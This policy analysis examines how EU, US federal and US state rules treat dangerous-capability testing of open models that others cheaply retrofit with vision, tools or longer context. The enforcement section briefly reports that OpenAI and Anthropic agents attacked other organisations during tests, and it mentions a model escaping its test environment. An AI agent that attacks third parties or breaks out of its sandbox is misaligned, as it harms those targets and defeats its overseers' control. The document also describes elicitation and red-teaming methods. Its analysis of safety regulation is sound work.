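A behavioural test would detect many retrofits that the one-third rule misses. A text-only model that gains vision can answer questions about images it previously couldn't process, even if the training cost only $2,000. But the test would need to concentrate on dangerous abilities, because fine-tuning a model to be friendlier could change most of its answers without adding any risk. Adding a biology tool could change only a few answers that matter a great deal.

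Changing the threshold so that every vision adapter created a new model with a new provider could also make safety worse, because the original developer could argue that vision was no longer its concern. The duty would pass from a large company with experts to whoever made the adapter. A behavioural test would work better as a trigger for a second assessment, with the original developer still responsible for foreseeing cheap changes.

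### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, require a developer to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

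These fines are large compared with the cost of testing, which was budgeted earlier at about $530,000 for a large developer. If skipping the tests raised the chance of a €15 million fine by four percentage points, the expected fine would rise by €600,000, which is more than the tests would cost. A €15 million fine could ruin a small open developer.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

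عرب 48 instead says the replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, were about safety and security. Mondaq's account is more detailed, so probably fewer companies than that had to answer safety questions. The requests don't mean that any company broke the law, and the Commission had announced no findings of a breach by 11 October.

In October the Commission confirmed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, among other companies, after their agents attacked other organisations during tests. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as warning that competition may lead companies to release products they haven't tested enough. She thinks the risks are currently concentrated in cybersecurity, but warns that people could later use highly capable models to develop biological weapons, or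 that terrorists could obtain such models. None of these reports mentions a retrofitted open model.

The case has also raised the question of when the rules begin to apply. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing unless a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market.

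Timing matters more for open models than for hosted ones. Signatories have to finish their risk assessment before release, but they can give the AI Office their report as late as the day of release. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The AI Office might therefore not learn that a developer left vision out of its risk assessment until the weights are already public. A rule requiring the report several weeks before an open release would give the AI Office time to object.

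The Commission is also drafting procedures for investigations and fines. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that under the draft, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit on imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. This would give the AI Office more time to examine whether a developer should have foreseen a retrofit made long after release.

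## What do United States guidance and state laws say?

US federal guidance advises developers to account for changes others may make to a model. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't call for testing every change. California came closest to requiring such tests in a 2024 bill, but the governor vetoed it. The laws that California and New York passed later largely let developers choose which tests to run.

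### A definition that included altered models

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. It defined "dual-use foundation models" as general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or "could be easily modified" to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating powerful cyberattacks.

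A text-only model could therefore do badly on a developer's laboratory questions and still meet the definition, if vision was easy to add and would make the model do well. The definition didn't specify what counted as easy, but a change that costs $2,000, or requires only a download, would be hard to exclude. A model could also meet the definition even if it refused dangerous requests. US AISI later adopted the definition for its own guidance, noting that it covers models with safeguards meant to block the dangerous uses.

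The definition covered more models than the reporting duty did. The order required companies to report safety test results to the government, but at first only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European Union's threshold. By the European Commission's approximation, a model with 120 billion parameters would pass that level only after about 139 trillion training tokens. A model below that level could meet the definition because it was easy to modify, but its developer would not have had to report test results.

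The order also asked for a study of models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration published it in July 2024 and advised against restricting open weights at that time. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the risks, and act if the evidence became strong enough, possibly by restricting some models. If the danger came from something outsiders had added to a released model, restrictions would come too late for that model.

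President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Three days later he signed another order that told officials to review every action the government had taken under the old one (Federal Register, 2025).

### Testing the version an attacker could build

US AISI published the second draft of NIST AI 800-1, its guide to misuse risk, five days before the repeal of Executive Order 14110. The order was one of the guide's legal bases, along with an Act of Congress and a national security memorandum. The guide sets objectives and lists practices for each, which developers may replace with others that work equally well.

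Practice 4.1 of US AISI's guidance recommends eliciting a model's best performance in dangerous capability tests, including by fine-tuning it. If an attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the developer should allow for the difference when it interprets the results. US AISI doesn't explain how to estimate how much extra effort would raise a model's score, so a developer that spends $10,000 on elicitation has to work out for itself what an attacker with $1 million could achieve.

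The next practice, on red-teaming, suggests that the developer can make up for some of the difference by giving its red team more access than an attacker would have, or by dividing the task into smaller pieces to make it easier. This advice concerns attempts to get around safeguards, but it has the same purpose as giving a text-only model an expert's description of a photograph.

The guidance also advises developers to test at several points, including when the model becomes part of a downstream system. The developer of an open model can follow this advice only by building a likely version of that system.

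The appendix on cyberattacks describes how to choose a scaffold. Testers set aside some practice tasks, try different scaffolds and prompts on them, and read the records to find out why the model failed. They then run the best scaffold on the real test. US AISI also suggests noting which tools the model tries to use during these runs and installing them. This is an easy way to find likely retrofits, because if a model keeps trying to use a missing debugger, an attacker might add one.

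### Tools and images in biology tests

Appendix D, on chemical and biological misuse, comes closest to recommending tests with vision. It says developers can include images and other kinds of input where relevant to a task. Its table of capabilities worth measuring includes "multimodal laboratory troubleshooting" (diagnosing failed experiments from more than text). The table classifies laboratory help as having both significant legitimate uses and serious potential for harm.

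The recommended tools extend beyond a browser to software for searching scientific papers, specialised biological models, interfaces to laboratory equipment, and imitation versions of commercial services such as DNA synthesis. US AISI also lists extra computation and access to reference material as additions that may make a model more capable, but it does not list a longer context window. The Federation of American Scientists' *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document* had asked for such advice in 2024.

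Developers would still have a lot of freedom under this appendix. It describes what organisations "can" do and, like the EU's code of practice, doesn't settle whether images are relevant to a model that can't process them.

A developer that leaves images out of its tests can at least disclose this. The guide suggests reporting which tools and kinds of input the model had in the tests, and any limits on their use. When tests of different configurations disagree, US AISI advises erring on the side of caution to avoid wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

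### Allowing for changes that nobody has tested

US AISI accepts that testing before release will miss things, because users may find new ways to improve a model or use tools "not contemplated during pre-deployment evaluations". It recommends considering this when interpreting the results, and suggests forecasting how much performance may rise as tools and scaffolds improve. For hacking, the predicted rise should be larger if the model works very differently from earlier ones, because existing scaffolds may not suit it.

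Practice 5.3 applies the same thinking to the decision to release. A developer should consider leaving a margin of safety, partly because attackers may learn how to "augment the model after it is deployed". Adding tools, vision or longer context would be examples of this. The developer should also record why it judged the risk acceptable, and could explain there how large a gain it allowed for.

The guide relies on forecasts because a test team with a few weeks can't realistically recreate the work of all the attackers, security companies and hobbyists who experiment with a model after its release. US AISI admits that better methods for estimating the effect of this work are still needed, so the guide tells developers to allow for later gains without giving them a reliable way to calculate them.

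It does include a simple calculation for cyberattacks that a developer could adapt. If a model automates a share s of an attacker's working time, the attacker can make 1 / (1 − s) times as many attacks. The added harm is then

added harm = baseline harm × (1 / (1 − s) − 1)

In US AISI's example, a model that automates 20% of the work lets each attacker make 25% more attacks, which adds a quarter of the baseline harm. Suppose that connecting the model to a terminal lets it automate 40% of the work. Each attacker can then make 67% more attacks than without the model, which adds two-thirds of the baseline harm. The terminal doubles the share of work the model does but multiplies the added harm by about 2.7, so a developer that assumed harm would grow in proportion to capability would leave too small a margin.

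The calculation is only a starting point. The effect would be smaller if each extra target is harder to break into than the last, and larger if cheaper attacks attract more attackers. The calculation also requires an estimate of how much work the retrofit would automate, and testing is usually the best way to get one.

### What the guide asks of people who add capabilities

Under the guide, people who adapt other developers' models can start with the original developer's information and should pay particular attention to the objectives on safeguards and monitoring for misuse. They would review the separate objective on measuring dangerous capabilities only "if necessary". A company that added vision to a text-only model could therefore follow the advice on safeguards and monitoring without running a virology test on the result.

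This is a weakness because whoever adapts the model is the first to have the finished combination. Under a better rule, anyone who adds a new kind of input or tool to a highly capable model would check whether the earlier safety results still apply.

US AISI also recommends that original developers monitor the channels through which people get a model after release, including versions altered by other companies. For open-weight models, it suggests that developers give people a way to report misuse and work with hosting platforms against versions intended to increase misuse. This second measure would cover a version trained to help with weapons, but not an ordinary vision adapter, even if the adapter had the same effect on a dangerous task.

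NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the second draft as more useful to open developers than the first. The draft stresses marginal risk throughout but doesn't explain how to compare a model with existing ones that have the same added tools, vision or longer context.

### What happened to the draft

NIST doesn't appear to have finalised NIST AI 800-1 or formally withdrawn it. The comment period ended on 15 March 2025, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists no later step in its entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. An update to Werner's (2024) article, *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, describes the draft as still active in August 2025. This is weak evidence of the draft's status, and a draft that has gone so long without being finalised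 gives developers little reason to change their plans.

NIST's newer guidance is mostly about how to run tests. In January 2026, the renamed institute, CAISI, published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks for language models and agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI plans further voluntary guidelines for other kinds of test. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, lists the draft among works that deal with scaffolds and test environments for agents in more depth.

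Such guidance could make tests of a model with and without a tool more reliable. But none of the three parts NIST describes covers how much safety margin to leave for later changes or whether to release the model, so AI 800-2 doesn't replace the older draft.

Two other documents are less relevant. NIST says that its AI 800-4 collects current practices and problems in monitoring AI after deployment. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST AI 200-2, a draft from August 2026 that gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own evaluations. A developer could use that method to design a retrofit test, but would have to decide for itself that it needed one.

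CAISI's stated priorities have also changed. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed them as spreading AI through the economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list has no separate item for misuse of American open models, though CAISI still tests companies' open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

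### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have gone much further. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and made their developers responsible for many altered versions, including copies combined with other software and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

The bill would have required a developer to write a safety plan before releasing a model, explaining how the developer's tests dealt with changes made after training. Those changes expressly included giving the model tools or data, removing its safeguards and integrating it into other software. Adding vision would also have counted, as either fine-tuning or a combination with other software. The bill would have barred release if the model or its altered versions posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm.

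Responsibility would have passed to the modifier only if the changes exceeded both the computing threshold and $10 million in cost. A $2,000 vision retrofit costs one five-thousandth of that amount. By the Commission's assumptions, $1 million of computing on H100 chips provides only about a fiftieth of the operations needed to reach the computing threshold. The original developer would therefore have remained responsible for nearly every retrofit in this debate.

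The bill still didn't require a separate test for each altered version. A developer could have tested representative changes and explained why they were enough. The bill also excluded harm from a combination of software if the original model hadn't materially contributed to that harm. For example, a developer would have been protected if its model had only written the menu text for someone else's hacking tool.

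Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Retrofits strengthen that objection, since a cheap addition can make a smaller model more capable while leaving its cost far below the bill's $100 million threshold. The veto therefore doesn't count against testing altered models.

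### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment.

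SB 53 has no express rule about testing altered versions. But it defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, which includes publishing the weights. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes foreseeable risk from deployment, so a developer that expects outsiders to add vision would have trouble explaining why its assessment ignored vision. The law lets the developer choose whether to test, forecast or leave a safety margin.

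The duty to follow the published framework may matter more. In its framework, for example, Meta promises to test its most capable open models with tools and scaffolds that outsiders could use. If Meta relies on that framework to comply with SB 53, skipping those tests could break the law and bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep such promises vague, because a developer that promises less has fewer commitments to violate.

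New York's legislature passed a stricter text, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have required developers to describe tests of whether their model could become more dangerous if someone modified it, ran it with more computing power or combined it with other software. That wording naturally covers added tools, vision and longer context.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Because the amended version follows California's approach, it probably requires little more than SB 53 does about changes made by others.

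| Measure | Status | Must the developer consider changes made by others? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 | Rescinded in January 2025 | Only in deciding whether a model met the definition |
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | Voluntary and apparently unfinished | Advised to, through tests, forecasts and a safety margin |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Yes, including tools, fine-tuning and combined software |
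| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not expressly, but foreseeable risks from release count |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Amended before taking effect | Yes, in its description of tests |
| RAISE Act as amended | In force from January 2027 | Probably only as far as under SB 53 |

All the state measures leave out models trained with less computation than their thresholds. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is at half of SB 53's threshold, so its developer has no duty to assess it, even if others could easily improve it. The same model would be at five times the European Union's threshold.

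### Federal policy on open models since 2025

The Trump administration has encouraged open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the choice between open and closed release to developers and called for the government to create a supportive environment for open models. The plan also gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a role in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, but it did not require testing open models with capabilities that others might add.

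The federal government has also tried to limit state regulation. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers still have to follow SB 53 unless a court or Congress intervenes. But the threat of a lawsuit makes states less likely to revive the stricter approach of SB 1047.

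Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, creates a category of "covered frontier models" for the government to examine early. The Congressional Research Service describes the oversight as voluntary, with no licence or approval required before release. Early examination of an open model could be valuable if government testers received the weights before publication and tested the model with likely additions, such as tools, vision or longer context. The developer would have to agree to that, and it could still publish the weights even if the results were bad.
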